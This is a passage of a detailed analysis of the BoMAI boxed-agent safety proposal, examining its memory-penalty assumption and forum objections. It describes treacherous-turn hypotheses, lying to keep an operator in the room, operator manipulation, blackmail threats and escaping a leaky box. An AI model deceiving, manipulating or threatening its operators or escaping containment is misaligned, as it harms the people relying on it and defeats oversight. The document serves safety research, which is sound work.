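Most importantly, the assumption is that modelling one environment, the room, together with part of the outside world always takes more memory than modelling the room alone, not that a trend holds across unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues propose, as the obvious next test, comparing an environment with a second one whose state space strictly contains the first's, but they found no existing data on this. Even a favourable result would describe typical models, while the proof needs the assumption to hold for every sufficiently accurate model. They write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter" and suggest that the assumption might follow from other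 reasonable ones.

### A smaller model that is slightly wrong

Models that are wrong only about events that never happen pose a problem for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss the following case, but their definitions allow it.

The proof lets $\mu$ be any perfectly accurate model, so we can choose the one that needs the least memory. Suppose it has 1,000 cells, which it needs in order to predict the operator's reaction to anything the agent could print, including a request to recite every poem they know. Suppose also that it uses its last cell only after such requests, and that neither BoMAI nor its mentor ever makes one. The same machine with 999 cells is also among BoMAI's hypotheses, which include every machine with every length of tape. This smaller model predicts everything that actually happens exactly as $\mu$ does, so it is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy for every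 $\varepsilon$, and it needs less memory than $\mu$.

The smaller model runs out of tape after a request for poems, and its rewards then become meaningless. If a benign model must match some recognizable feature of the world, this one is non-benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption is false. The model is harmless, because its mistakes give the agent no reason to interfere with anything outside, but the proof fails if even one such model exists.

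A broader reading of the definition would save the assumption, but the theorem would then prove very little. Taken literally, a real-world feature can be any function of the state of the world. The computer's memory contains everything the agent has printed, so some function reads this text and returns whatever the 999-cell model predicts, which would make that model benign. But a similar function exists for Stored, the model in which the reward is the number in memory when the next episode begins. After reading the strange text, it would use random noise in the room to return the value 1 in nine cases out of ten. Since this function depends only on the room, Stored would count as benign too, although an agent that planned with it would still have an incentive to get someone to alter the memory.

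The definition has to restrict which features count. The early version apparently had such a limit, which the published definition lacks. When a forum commenter suggested that there might be features arbitrarily close to any given one, Cohen answered that there are only finitely many short English sentences.

A model smaller than $\mu$ can also be dangerous. In the earlier example, Stored needed 1,010 cells. If simplifying the room in ways that never matter in practice saves 15 cells, a simplified Stored needs only 995, which is fewer than $\mu$ needs, so Lemma 1 doesn't exclude it. But the same simplification reduces Entered, the benign model in which the reward is the number the operator types, to 985 cells. The two simplified models predict actual events equally well, so BoMAI still prefers the benign one if $\beta$ is small enough.

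This suggests comparing each non-benign model with a benign counterpart instead of with $\mu$. Suppose every non-benign model has a benign counterpart that makes the same predictions about what actually happens, needs at least one fewer cell, and has a program at most $K$ bits longer. If $\beta$ is below $2^{-K}$, BoMAI would then never choose a non-benign model, even in its first episode. Cohen used a similar idea on the forum when he compared the computing time of a malign model with that of the "corresponding" benign one. Neither paper uses an assumption of this form, and nobody has shown that every non-benign model has such a counterpart.

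### Reusing the operator's thoughts

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gave a different reason why modelling outside events might take no extra computing resources. People imagine the consequences of their actions before they act, so a model that predicts the operator in detail has to simulate the operator's expectations about life after the episode. A non-benign model could use these expectations as its forecast of the outside world.

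Cohen accepted part of this. He wrote that if the operator's forecast is about as accurate as the world-model, a clever model could reuse the computation. But he didn't expect the operator to think about everything in the outside world that affects later episodes, so a non-benign model would still need some extra computation. He would have liked to derive this from a simpler principle, that the quickest way to simulate one possible future does not involve simulating another that excludes it, but he couldn't find a way to formalize it. Another commenter doubted that the principle was true in general, since one can imagine a fractal world in which every detail of one possible future reappears somewhere in another.

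Krueger criticized the penalty on computing time, but his objection also applies to the penalty on memory, where Cohen's reply is weaker. With the memory penalty, a model can work out how one episode affects the next on the unlimited tape, where memory use doesn't count. During the episode, a model like Stored needs only a prediction of whether anyone will alter the reward, and experience never tests its predictions about tampering as long as nobody tampers. If the model already simulates an operator who intends to start the tampering process, it can look up that intention, which might take some extra rules but no extra memory cells.

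The 2021 prior does penalise extra rules, because it counts a machine's internal states as memory. But adding 1,000 states to a machine that has a million counts as adding only about 0.0014 cells. With $\beta=0.01$, this reduces the model's weight by less than 1%. The prior's other term, which favours machines with fewer states, would reduce it much more. In this case, BoMAI's protection comes from the ordinary preference for simple programs, and the memory penalty intended to provide it adds almost nothing.

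### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI's world-models are programs, and that some programs simulate an entire universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that someone in another world uses part of theirs as a source of predictions. They could then choose predictions that influence that other world.

While the agents' predictions are accurate, Bayes' rule gives their program more weight. If they want influence, their best strategy is to predict accurately until their program is BoMAI's leading model, then make a false prediction when it matters most. For example, they could predict the maximum reward for a text that would lead the operator, after leaving the room, to do what the agents want. BoMAI would print this text only because its model predicts a high reward for it. The participants called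 this change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

Such a program also has to outscore honest ones, and Wei Dai argued that it could. An ordinary computer is thought to need exponentially more time to simulate quantum systems as they grow, so a prior that penalizes computing time makes an exact simulation of the real world extremely improbable. BoMAI would therefore have to use a faster approximation of the operator for a long time. Writing down a good approximation directly might take a very long program, but a short program could simulate a mind that invents one. Wei Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, rather than a list of solutions to all the problems on the way.

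Christiano put the argument in terms of program length. The laws of physics might take $n$ bits to write down, while a direct description of a fast approximation takes a much larger number, $N$. Simulated scientists would need only about $n$ bits to arrive at the laws, and could then derive the approximation by reasoning. Cohen awarded Wei Dai $120 for this objection, the largest of his prizes, and gave Christiano $35 for his version.

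Cohen first replied that BoMAI plans with a single model. If an agent averages over all its models, many groups of simulated reasoners could combine their influence, and he thought that even a fiftieth of the total weight might let them take over the world. If the agent uses only its best model, reasoners in the other models have no influence. Christiano didn't see how this helped. He suspected that, for most possible laws of physics, the simplest model would itself contain such reasoners.

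Cohen's second reply was that simulation adds overhead. Suppose the simulated reasoners use algorithm A to predict the operator. The program that simulates them has to run their world, run A inside it and decide when to deviate, so it must be slower than A alone. He was 97% confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world makes it at least twice as slow. Wei Dai answered that the slower program might still be shorter, and that length would matter more than speed if the penalty on time was mild enough to let BoMAI become competent.

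Another commenter thought the overhead could disappear completely, because a small flaw in the simulated world's physics might let its inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine. Wei Dai, who had at first thought the same, pointed out that some machines don't allow this. But he argued that a program could include the most heavily used part of the prediction algorithm from the start, which would avoid most of the slowdown.

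Cohen replied that every such shortcut makes the program longer. With enough shortcuts, all that remains is algorithm A plus a treacherous turn, which is longer than A alone. The treacherous program is therefore at a disadvantage at that extreme, and overhead may put it at a disadvantage at the other, where it simulates a whole universe. But the argument doesn't rule out a treacherous program between the two that has the advantage. Cohen asked for a specific shortcut that would refute his argument, and the participants did not settle the question.

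### The earlier priors and the lookup table

The first version of the prior had roughly this form:

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto 2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(s_k)}\,\beta^{\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ was the number of computing steps the model could use per episode, not the number of memory cells. $K(s_k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s_k$, the description of machine $k$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. The prior penalized the steps the machine used, but not the steps needed to produce the machine's description.

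Christiano found a loophole in the penalty for slow computation. Suppose an honest simulation of physics takes $10^{15}$ steps and $\beta$ is 0.999. The penalty then reduces the simulation's weight by a factor of about $e^{10^{12}}$. But a short program could simulate physics in advance, work out the right prediction for every possible exchange in the first $N$ episodes, and write these predictions into a machine's description as a lookup table. The machine then only has to look up the answers, so it incurs almost no time penalty.

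The program for the table has to specify $N$, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The penalty on time would begin to matter only once specifying $N$ took about a trillion bits. By Christiano's estimate, that happens when $N$ exceeds the busy beaver number for $10^{12}$, which is roughly the largest number that a program of that length can print before it stops. Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so the penalty would have no effect for any number of episodes people could ever run, and reasoners inside a hypothesis would not be penalized for their overhead.

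Cohen had already thought about precomputed answers, but didn't recall noticing how serious the problem was before the limit. He put the chance that simulated reasoners would dominate this prior at about one in five, called that very high, and conceded the point. Christiano received $90 for it. In May 2019, Cohen changed the prior to depend on how many internal states a machine has instead of the length of its description. The conference version replaced the penalty on time with one on memory, and two of the assumptions that the early proof needed became obsolete.

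### Unlimited computation between episodes

The present prior appears to have its own loophole, because a model can use unlimited time and memory between episodes. Cohen and colleagues don't list simulated reasoners among their concerns in the 2021 paper, so the 2019 arguments have to be applied to this prior separately.

Christiano's lookup table no longer works. A machine could compute the table between episodes, but during an episode it can use only what fits into its $\ell$ cells. With 1,000 possible texts at each of ten timesteps, the table would need at least $10^{30}$ entries. The machine could build the table into its rules instead, but the 2021 prior penalizes this too.

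Wei Dai's argument from quantum physics is also no longer persuasive, because the present prior doesn't penalize computation time. By a standard result in complexity theory, an ordinary computer with enough time needs only a moderate amount of memory to simulate a quantum computer.

Cohen's argument from overhead fails because the whole simulated universe can sit on the unlimited tape and run only between episodes, without any penalty. Before each episode, its inhabitants can decide whether the predictor should be honest this time, then write a compact one into the $\ell$ cells. A dishonest predictor needn't use more memory than an honest one, so reducing $\beta$ doesn't help exclude it.

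Unpenalized computation helps honest programs too. In 2019, Cohen argued that a program could search through all fast approximations of physics and choose the best, and that this program would be only slightly longer than the laws of physics. Christiano objected that such a slow program would have almost no weight under a penalty on time. That penalty no longer applies to computation between episodes, so an honest program could run the search then and find a predictor as compact as any that simulated scientists could invent.

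The outcome then depends mostly on which program is shorter, and nobody knows which is. The honest program has to specify our physics, the location of the room and a method of search, while the competing program has to specify a simple universe whose inhabitants are interested in ours.

Theorem 5 seems to offer some protection, since a hypothesis that makes false predictions about actual events eventually loses its lead. But another commenter on the forum described a hypothesis that can steer BoMAI without making any. It correctly predicts the results of anything the mentor would do and of one other text, which it has selected for its effects on the outside world. For all other texts, it predicts a reward of zero.

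Suppose the mentor's best proposal would earn 0.7, the selected text would earn 0.75, and an excellent proposal would earn 0.9. The model predicts that the excellent proposal would earn nothing, so BoMAI prints the selected text. It receives 0.75, as predicted, and the model loses no weight. BoMAI also does better than its mentor, as Theorem 4 requires, so the model's error about the excellent proposal could go uncorrected forever.

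Cohen replied that if the model selects the text by its effects outside, the early version's assumption about useless computation excludes it, and that otherwise the model is benign. The commenter accepted this. The present assumption, however, is about memory, and the model can select the text between episodes, when its memory use isn't counted. During the episode, it doesn't have to simulate the operator's reaction to the texts it rejects, so it may need less memory than the true model.

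The model's zeros also don't depend on any outside effects of the agent's text, because the selection comes before the episode. The model is therefore benign on the broad reading of the definition. An agent that planned with it would have no ambitions in the outside world, but the agent's text would serve the ambitions of whoever made the selection.

### Choosing the penalty in practice

Wei Dai also asked how anyone would find the right value of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is tiny, the leading model does almost no computation and predicts at random, so BoMAI is useless. As $\beta$ increases, BoMAI becomes competent sooner, but at some point it becomes unsafe. Cohen advised approaching the right value from below, since an agent that treats the world as a series of coin tosses is not dangerous. Wei Dai answered that designers could still overshoot if the safe range was narrow, and that there might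 be no value at which BoMAI is both safe and able to answer difficult questions. Designers couldn't use trial and error to find out, because a mistake might be disastrous.

Wei Dai then pointed out that the penalty applies only once, while the evidence for a more accurate model keeps accumulating. Whatever the value of $\beta$, BoMAI moves through increasingly accurate models towards the truth. He doubted that a small $\beta$ would make this process safer, since it would give malign models more opportunities to rank first. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh simplicity when a malign model and a benign one are equally accurate; it doesn't have to outweigh accuracy. He added that a single value of $\beta$ works for all models, as the order of the limits in the proof shows. Both points also hold for the published penalty on memory, provided that malign models need more memory.

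A safe value of $\beta$ delays learning. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells, a cruder model needs ten, and each episode provides one bit of evidence for the true model. With $\beta=0.01$, the true model overtakes the cruder one after about 6,600 episodes, which is nearly two years at ten episodes a day. The two values of $\beta$ that kept the risk of failure to 1% in the earlier calculation were much smaller. With $9.5\times10^{-9}$, the delay is about 26,000 episodes, or seven years, and with $10^{-303}$ it is about a million episodes, or 270 years. Models of intermediate size would make BoMAI useful before then, but a model of a room with a person in it would also need far more than 1,000 cells.

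Cohen suggested a way to shorten the wait. The designers would set $\beta$ to a safe value, collect enough observations to make human-level performance possible, and exclude all models that use fewer than some minimum number of computing steps. They would then raise this minimum until BoMAI performed at a human level. He assumed that a malign model always takes longer than the corresponding benign one by at least some constant factor, so that small enough increases would reach the benign model first.

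The same method would work with a minimum number of memory cells, but the margin could be small. Raising the minimum from 995 to 1,005 would exclude Entered, which has 1,000 cells, and leave Stored, which has 1,010, ranked first. BoMAI's performance in tests wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Before the limit

Theorem 5 allows any finite number of dangerous episodes. A non-benign model with a large lead can stay ahead after many failed predictions. Suppose it gives a reward a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.01. Each failure reduces its lead by about 6.6 bits. BoMAI will act on it four times before changing models if it starts 20 bits ahead of the best benign model, and 151 times if it starts 1,000 bits ahead.

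One commenter on the forum noted that simulated reasoners could cause trouble any finite number of times without contradicting the theorem. A single success could be enough for a disaster. The commenter also noted that the argument assumes people manage to keep running episodes in the meantime. Wei Dai asked whether the paper mentioned this assumption, and Cohen thought it didn't. The published theorem is about infinite sequences of episodes, so it doesn't cover a catastrophe that ends the sequence. Wei Dai also asked for a concrete limit on how long BoMAI would take to become benign, but Cohen had not yet worked through the question carefully.

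Christiano argued that, in the limit, BoMAI would not act on tampering models even without any special treatment of memory. He thought this kind of safety was easier to achieve than Cohen suggested, as long as nothing went irreversibly wrong before then. He also doubted that the special treatment achieved the stronger result Cohen wanted, because many things other than memory could cause similar problems. Cohen replied that his proof shows BoMAI's predictions about dangerous actions become harmless without BoMAI ever having to try those actions.

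This is an advantage over trial and error, but only for models that the memory penalty excludes. The steering hypothesis is an example of the problem Christiano had in mind. Its false predictions also remain untested, and the penalty may not exclude it.

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before the limit. They argue that BoMAI will learn the door rule (it gets no more reward once the door opens) before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world. It is plausible that BoMAI will learn the rule. Suppose a rival model assigns probability one half to a positive reward at every timestep after the door opens. If the mentor has the operator leave five timesteps early in each of 20 episodes, the resulting 100 zero rewards make this model less likely by a factor of $2^{100}$.

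The speed at which BoMAI learns about the outside world is less certain, because it depends on what the operators type. If they supply large amounts of medical research, as in the paper's example about cancer, BoMAI could learn a lot very quickly.

The door rule also doesn't rule out Stored, because someone could still overwrite the rewards later, and simulated reasoners would predict the zeros correctly too.

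Cohen made another informal argument on the forum, which he labelled "shady". He argued that, to an agent with limited computation, the best predictions any program could make within the same limit would be as good as the true probabilities. The safety theorem might therefore apply to these predictions in the same way, and much sooner. If this was wrong but $\beta$ was safe, he wrote, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous. But the best predictions within a limited budget may be exactly those that simulated reasoners produce, and the argument gives no reason to expect those reasoners to stay honest.

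If the mentor took all the early episodes, the designers would have to choose how many episodes to give the mentor without knowing how many are enough. A hypothesis that contains patient reasoners would also predict those episodes accurately, so it could have a larger lead over cruder models when BoMAI took over. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as a step towards agents that are unambitious for their entire lifetimes, but guaranteeing that would need a different kind of proof.

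## What an unambitious agent could still do wrong, and what it is good for

If the Space Requirements Assumption is true and BoMAI has passed the episode after which it plans only with benign models, it has no use for anything outside the room. But it still maximizes reward, and the reward comes from a person who can be wrong.

### Answers that convince

When an operator asks BoMAI to solve a problem, it looks for the text that will get the highest score. Cohen and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that this gives it an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer. Suppose it can print either a sound but untidy proposal that the operator would score at 0.7 or an elegant one with a hidden flaw that would get 0.9. It prints the flawed one, even if its world-model contains all the information needed to detect the flaw.

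Wei Dai's question about whether some symptoms call for emergency treatment adds a second incentive, which is to keep the operator from leaving. Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each satisfying answer. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, it earns only 0.8, because the operator leaves and the other nine rewards are zero. If it answers no and the operator believes it and stays to ask other questions, it can earn 8.0. Even if an operator who saw through the lie gave no reward for the whole episode, lying would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being believed was above one in ten.

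Cohen thought his general admission that BoMAI gives plausible answers already covered this case, but it does so only partly. It covers the problem that an operator who can't judge the answer can't reward the truth. It doesn't cover the effect of the zero rewards after the operator leaves, which make BoMAI prefer the false answer to an equally plausible true one. The same problem arises with any good answer that would send the operator out of the room, including a research proposal so promising that they want to test it at once. BoMAI would earn more reward by withholding such an answer until the last timestep.

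Cohen and his co-authors don't consider this kind of deception dangerous. The agent has no goals in the outside world, so people can adjust the setup until it works, as they do when present AI systems misbehave. They couldn't do this with an agent that threatened everyone's existence.

This defence only works if people notice the failure and can recover from it, and unambitiousness guarantees neither. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that he would naturally ask BoMAI how to make a safe AGI that doesn't have BoMAI's limits. If BoMAI gave a convincing wrong answer and somebody built the AGI it described, the harm could be as great as any that an ambitious agent would cause, although BoMAI would not have aimed at it.

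### Manipulating the operator

One forum commenter expected a sufficiently powerful agent to "hack" the operator whenever it would otherwise get a reward below 1. The setup could then never solve a problem harder than hacking the operator.

Cohen expected hacking to be pretty hard compared with other tasks. Wei Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. He worried more about two subtler methods. The agent might persuade the operator to adopt a worldview in which the agent deserved the maximum reward, or it might give a series of answers that felt extremely insightful and invited more questions.

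*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how persuasive text on a screen can be. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters shifted the ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

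The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

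That last result is directly relevant to convincing but incorrect answers. The experiments are much weaker evidence about hypnosis, because shifting answers to a policy question by 13 points is much less than controlling what an operator types. The participants were online volunteers, whereas an operator could have training and would expect manipulation. But a typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, while BoMAI would have a record of every earlier exchange with its operators. It is also supposed to become far more capable than any of the systems in the experiments.

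Wei Dai suggested limiting the number and length of the answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results give this some support. BoMAI's designers already have to choose a maximum length for each message, so they could choose a short one. The benefit may be limited, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### Ideas that leave with the operator

Manipulation inside the room may have effects outside it. Wei Dai worried that an operator who had adopted the agent's view of the world, or been dazzled by its answers, would want to spread them. His concern was bad but extremely persuasive ideas, rather than an operator who takes over the world. Such ideas could permanently limit what humanity achieves, for example by preventing people from ever solving certain moral and philosophical problems. Cohen awarded him $40 for describing a plausible dangerous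 side effect.

Cohen accepted that BoMAI might favour texts that made the operator devoted to it. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach the operator how. More generally, he argued that surprising things mostly happen only when something is optimizing for them. Both agreed that a superintelligence could probably corrupt humanity's values if it set out to, but they disagreed about how likely an agent was to do so by accident when it was only trying to please one person in a closed room.

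The accident would not be entirely random, because an idea that persuades one reader may persuade the next for the same reasons. Cohen acknowledged that his case for BoMAI's usefulness relies on a similar connection. It assumes that satisfying the operator tends to produce technological progress in the outside world, which BoMAI also doesn't aim for.

On the other hand, BoMAI would tailor its text to one reader, who would then have to persuade other people without its help and at human speed. Persuasion also fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about ordinary persuasion, but the result is an average over many people and ten ordinary policy issues, whereas Wei Dai worried about a single exceptional idea that needs only a few committed believers to spread.

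### Threats

Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about blackmail than deception. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards. Since its objective doesn't include that world, it would have no incentive to disable the threat.

"Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence" gives two reasons for not finding threats from BoMAI extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making the operator its agent, knowingly or unknowingly, after they leave the room. The operator can therefore avoid the threatened outcome by doing nothing outside the room, which makes it hard for BoMAI to threaten anything credibly. Second, even if BoMAI could make credible threats, an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible thing to threaten.

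Doing nothing is easy when the operator knows what to avoid. Suppose BoMAI describes a cheap chemical process, then reveals that the process has a dangerous fault and offers to name the fault in return for a reward of 1. The operator can refuse, leave the room and never mention the process again. Doing nothing is harder if BoMAI claims that something the operator has already read will lead them to do harm in a way they won't recognize. An operator who believed this would have to avoid acting on anything from that episode, perhaps for years.

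Consistently refusing to give in to threats would help, because BoMAI makes a threat only if its model predicts that the threat will raise the current episode's reward. Operators provide evidence against models that predict this when they respond to a threat by pressing the button, which makes every remaining reward in the episode zero, and evidence for them when they give in.

The reply about doing nothing also doesn't cover threats about what happens inside the computer. BoMAI could claim that the people in its simulations would suffer unless it got its reward. This would be a bluff, because BoMAI chooses only the text it prints, not what its world-models compute. But the simulations themselves may be a problem, even if BoMAI never mentions them.

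### Suffering inside the world-models

A forum user called cousin_it asked how BoMAI would know to avoid running simulations that contained a lot of suffering. Cohen answered that it wouldn't, that somebody would have to add this feature, and that he would welcome ideas on how.

To predict what an operator will type, an accurate world-model may have to simulate that person in great detail, along with other people who influence them. BoMAI considers an enormous number of such models. Philosophers disagree about whether a detailed simulation of a person in pain is itself in pain. If it is, BoMAI could create a vast amount of suffering without outputting anything. Unambitiousness doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the agent's reasons for acting, and the suffering would come from its thinking.

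The exchange was about the early version, but the published one has the same problem. Its hypotheses include every machine of the specified type, and it allows unlimited computation between episodes, which is when an accurate model computes what has happened in the outside world. Designers couldn't simply remove the models that cause the problem, because the true world-model would probably be one of them, and the theorems require it to have a prior weight above zero.

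### Whether safety depends on an easy reward

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter argued that the operator's weakness makes the design safe, because an agent that can get full reward by an easy route never tries a harder one. Manipulating the operator is such an easy route, so it works as a "safety valve".

On this view, safety and usefulness conflict directly. The harder the operator is to manipulate, the more likely that escaping the room is easier. If the operator were hard to fool and unwilling to give the maximum reward, the agent would have a strong incentive to gain whatever power it needed. The commenter thought that nothing else in the design really mattered for safety, and that the agent could even explore without a mentor.

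Cohen disagreed, attributing the design's safety to the secure box. He would reach the commenter's conclusion too if the box leaked, but he didn't think a promise of easy reward would save anyone in that case.

The commenter had mentioned that the valve fails if the agent prefers a 99.99% chance of full reward to a 99.98% chance. This exception supports Cohen, because a reward maximizer does have that preference. Suppose flattering the operator would earn 9.8 out of 10 in an episode, while escaping through a leak and seizing the controls would earn 9.9. An agent content with 9.5 would stick to flattery, but BoMAI would escape. In a sealed room, BoMAI can't escape during the episode and would earn nothing by escaping afterwards, so it has no reason to try, however stubborn the operator is.

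The valve might still help before BoMAI becomes unambitious. In the earlier example of Stored, the model in which someone can overwrite the reward later, the agent expected a reward of 0.7 for an honest proposal and 0.92 for the text that led to tampering. If it could charm the operator into giving 0.95, it would do that instead. But it would still choose a tampering plan with an expected reward of 0.96, so the valve is not a reliable protection.

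This dispute matters to anyone who wants to make BoMAI's answers more trustworthy. The room's owners can make the operator as hard to manipulate as they like if the room is secure, but if it has a leak, each such improvement gives the agent a stronger reason to use the leak.

### Asking again, watching the operator, and debate

Cohen and his co-authors propose repeated questioning as a remedy for convincing but wrong answers. If people discover that one of BoMAI's solutions was faulty, a team of operators who now understand the problem better goes in to hear a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If the argument persuades them, they will be even better at judging the proposal.

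Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI also optimizes the second answer for sounding good. The team would therefore need a counterargument to the counterargument, and so on through a tree of possible arguments. If each claim had three serious objections, following the tree for five levels would take 363 further episodes. Cohen agreed that the search was exponential, but expected operators to become noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then be BoMAI's best way to seem convincing. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that the agent would have many ways to mislead a human judge, and that the operators would spend their time discovering them one after another.

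Wei Dai also saw a danger in repeatedly patching the design. If 1% of all forms of manipulation are catastrophic, people who abandon the design the first time BoMAI manipulates an operator face a 1% risk. If they instead block each form and try again until they have seen 20 forms, the risk is about 18%. Cohen wasn't persuaded, because he didn't think manipulation aimed only at reward was likely to be catastrophic.

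His second remedy is to divide the room in two and add an observer, who would watch the person talking to BoMAI for signs of hypnosis. The observer could do nothing except end the episode, and would do so if the operator tried to communicate with them. In an earlier variant, the observer could set all the episode's rewards to zero.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of observer, with encouraging results. People made decisions with the help of an AI that was secretly steering them towards a particular choice, while a second AI read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warnings more than halved how often the steering succeeded, though they also made people somewhat more suspicious of honest assistants. In simulated conversations, even observers much weaker than the manipulator helped.

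Cohen's observer would watch the operator instead of reading the text. This would make the observer harder to manipulate, but they would miss a false argument that the operator calmly accepted. BoMAI would also learn from every episode that an observer cut short, so the remaining manipulation would be the kind that doesn't look like manipulation. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, an ordinary language model instructed to pursue a hidden goal succeeded in manipulating people nearly a third of the time despite the warnings.

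The third remedy is debate. In the version Cohen and colleagues described in 2021, two myopic agents in the sealed room argue over a yes-or-no question. One gets the reward if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The hope is that convincing but incorrect arguments become rare when an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in them.

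Each agent has to predict the other, but neither can fully simulate an opponent that is simulating it. Cohen suggested that each agent could treat the environment as responding to both agents' actions, and plan for whichever action by its opponent would be worst for it.

Wei Dai found a harder problem, which is that a debater about to lose can claim that its opponent is hacking the judge's mind and that the judge must stop reading. Asking the opponent for a reply is dangerous if the claim is true, but obeying a false claim lets the debater win by lying. Cohen proposed that a debater who asked the judge to stop reading should win with a probability of only 25%. Wei Dai answered that this would make hacking the judge a good strategy, since a debater caught doing it would still win 75% of the time.

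Cohen's final answer was that the accuser should have to expose the trick in words. This works only if mystifying a judge is harder than seeing through someone else's mystification. Wei Dai compared the judge to a computer with a security hole, where no explanation from the other side will stop an attack once it has started. Dai couldn't find an argument for this assumption in the original debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

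The published version came after the exchange but doesn't remove the problem. The experiments on persuasion don't settle it either, because their participants failed to notice false claims when no opponent was there to point them out.

### Work that fits in the room

BoMAI is most useful for tasks whose results somebody can check before the door opens. If the task is to prove a mathematical theorem, a proof checker inside the room could give the rewards automatically, which Cohen and colleagues allow for simple tasks. The agent could not persuade the checker to accept an invalid proof, although a bug in the checker might let one through.

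On the forum, Cohen extended this to chemistry. An automated system could read BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, make the protein, measure how it behaves and base the reward on the measurement. This would reward real success instead of plausibility. But the agent could then act by creating molecules as well as by printing text, and Cohen said the example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box".

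Solutions to most valuable problems are harder to check. In Cohen's example, an eminent cancer researcher goes into the room, asks the agent for a research proposal, then leaves and tests it. The proposal may be worthless, but the researcher returns having learned something from the failure. Cohen thought a correct idea would probably appear after enough rounds, because the proposals would have to seem plausible to a researcher who was getting better at judging them.

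The tests improve the researcher's judgment, and they are more trustworthy than another round of questions because BoMAI has no incentive to influence their results. But BoMAI receives its reward before a test begins, so a failed trial doesn't reduce that reward. The result only changes what BoMAI will have to do to convince the researcher in later episodes. The process is also slow because each round takes as long as the test, which can be years for a medical treatment.

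Some advice fails in ways that no single test reveals. Another forum commenter gave the example of a plan to build wind farms everywhere, which looks good until the turbines kill so many birds that pests multiply. An AI that kept working could then adjust its advice, but BoMAI's episode would have ended by that point.

Many current AI systems work differently. METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, tracks the length of the tasks that agents complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has grown from minutes to hours.

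An agent could do some work of this length in a sealed room, if all the materials and a way of scoring the result fit inside. It couldn't deal with customers or run a live computer network from there, because those jobs require it to affect the outside world before it has finished. Longer episodes also make manipulation more of a problem, since Wei Dai's estimate of 90% was for an agent with plenty of time and text.

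### Rewarding better predictions

Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant of BoMAI meant to give operators true information without anyone having to judge its answers. They call a statement enlightening if it helps people make better predictions.

This agent gets no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a hypothetical event and enters a credence $c$, the probability they assign to it. People outside later record in a log whether the event happened. The agent maximizes the expected value of

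$$\log(c)\,[\text{event happens}]+\log(1-c)\,[\text{event does not happen}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if its content is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent's model gives an event a probability of 0.9. If the operator enters 0.6, the agent's expected score is about −0.55, using natural logarithms. The score rises to −0.33 if the operator enters 0.9, but falls to −0.47 at 0.99. The agent scores highest when the operator's belief matches its model's prediction, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

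The agent might still try to make the predicted event happen. To prevent this, Cohen and his co-authors have the agent predict the log as a sequence that doesn't depend on its actions, so it sees no way to rig the results. They keep the sealed room because without it, the agent would have an incentive to seize power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

This was Cohen's original idea, and he simplified it into BoMAI when he realized the same setup would work for an ordinary reward-maximizer. In 2019, he described one of its weaknesses. If asked how to cure cancer, the agent might reply that the operator has more gaps in their knowledge of economics and teach them that instead. He suggested choosing the events to match the question.

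Another weakness is that the agent only needs the operator to enter the right number. It could tell them what to type for each event it expects to come up, which would improve the score without helping anyone understand the subject. The method also applies only to questions that events eventually settle. Cohen said in 2019 that he didn't mean to convey much confidence that it would work. Neither this variant nor the debate version has its own safety theorem.

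### Competing with less restricted systems

Christiano questioned whether BoMAI would be worth using. If designers had a great model of physics and didn't care about cost, he expected it would be safer and more useful to simulate a person and give them a long time to think.

Christiano judged BoMAI by its usefulness per unit of computation. Its planning step considers every possible sequence of actions, so the work doubles with each additional yes-or-no choice. Twenty choices require about a million evaluations, and a hundred require about $10^{30}$. Christiano was willing to bet that BoMAI would not be smarter than a group with as many people as there are evaluations, because the group could always carry out the same search and would probably think of something better.

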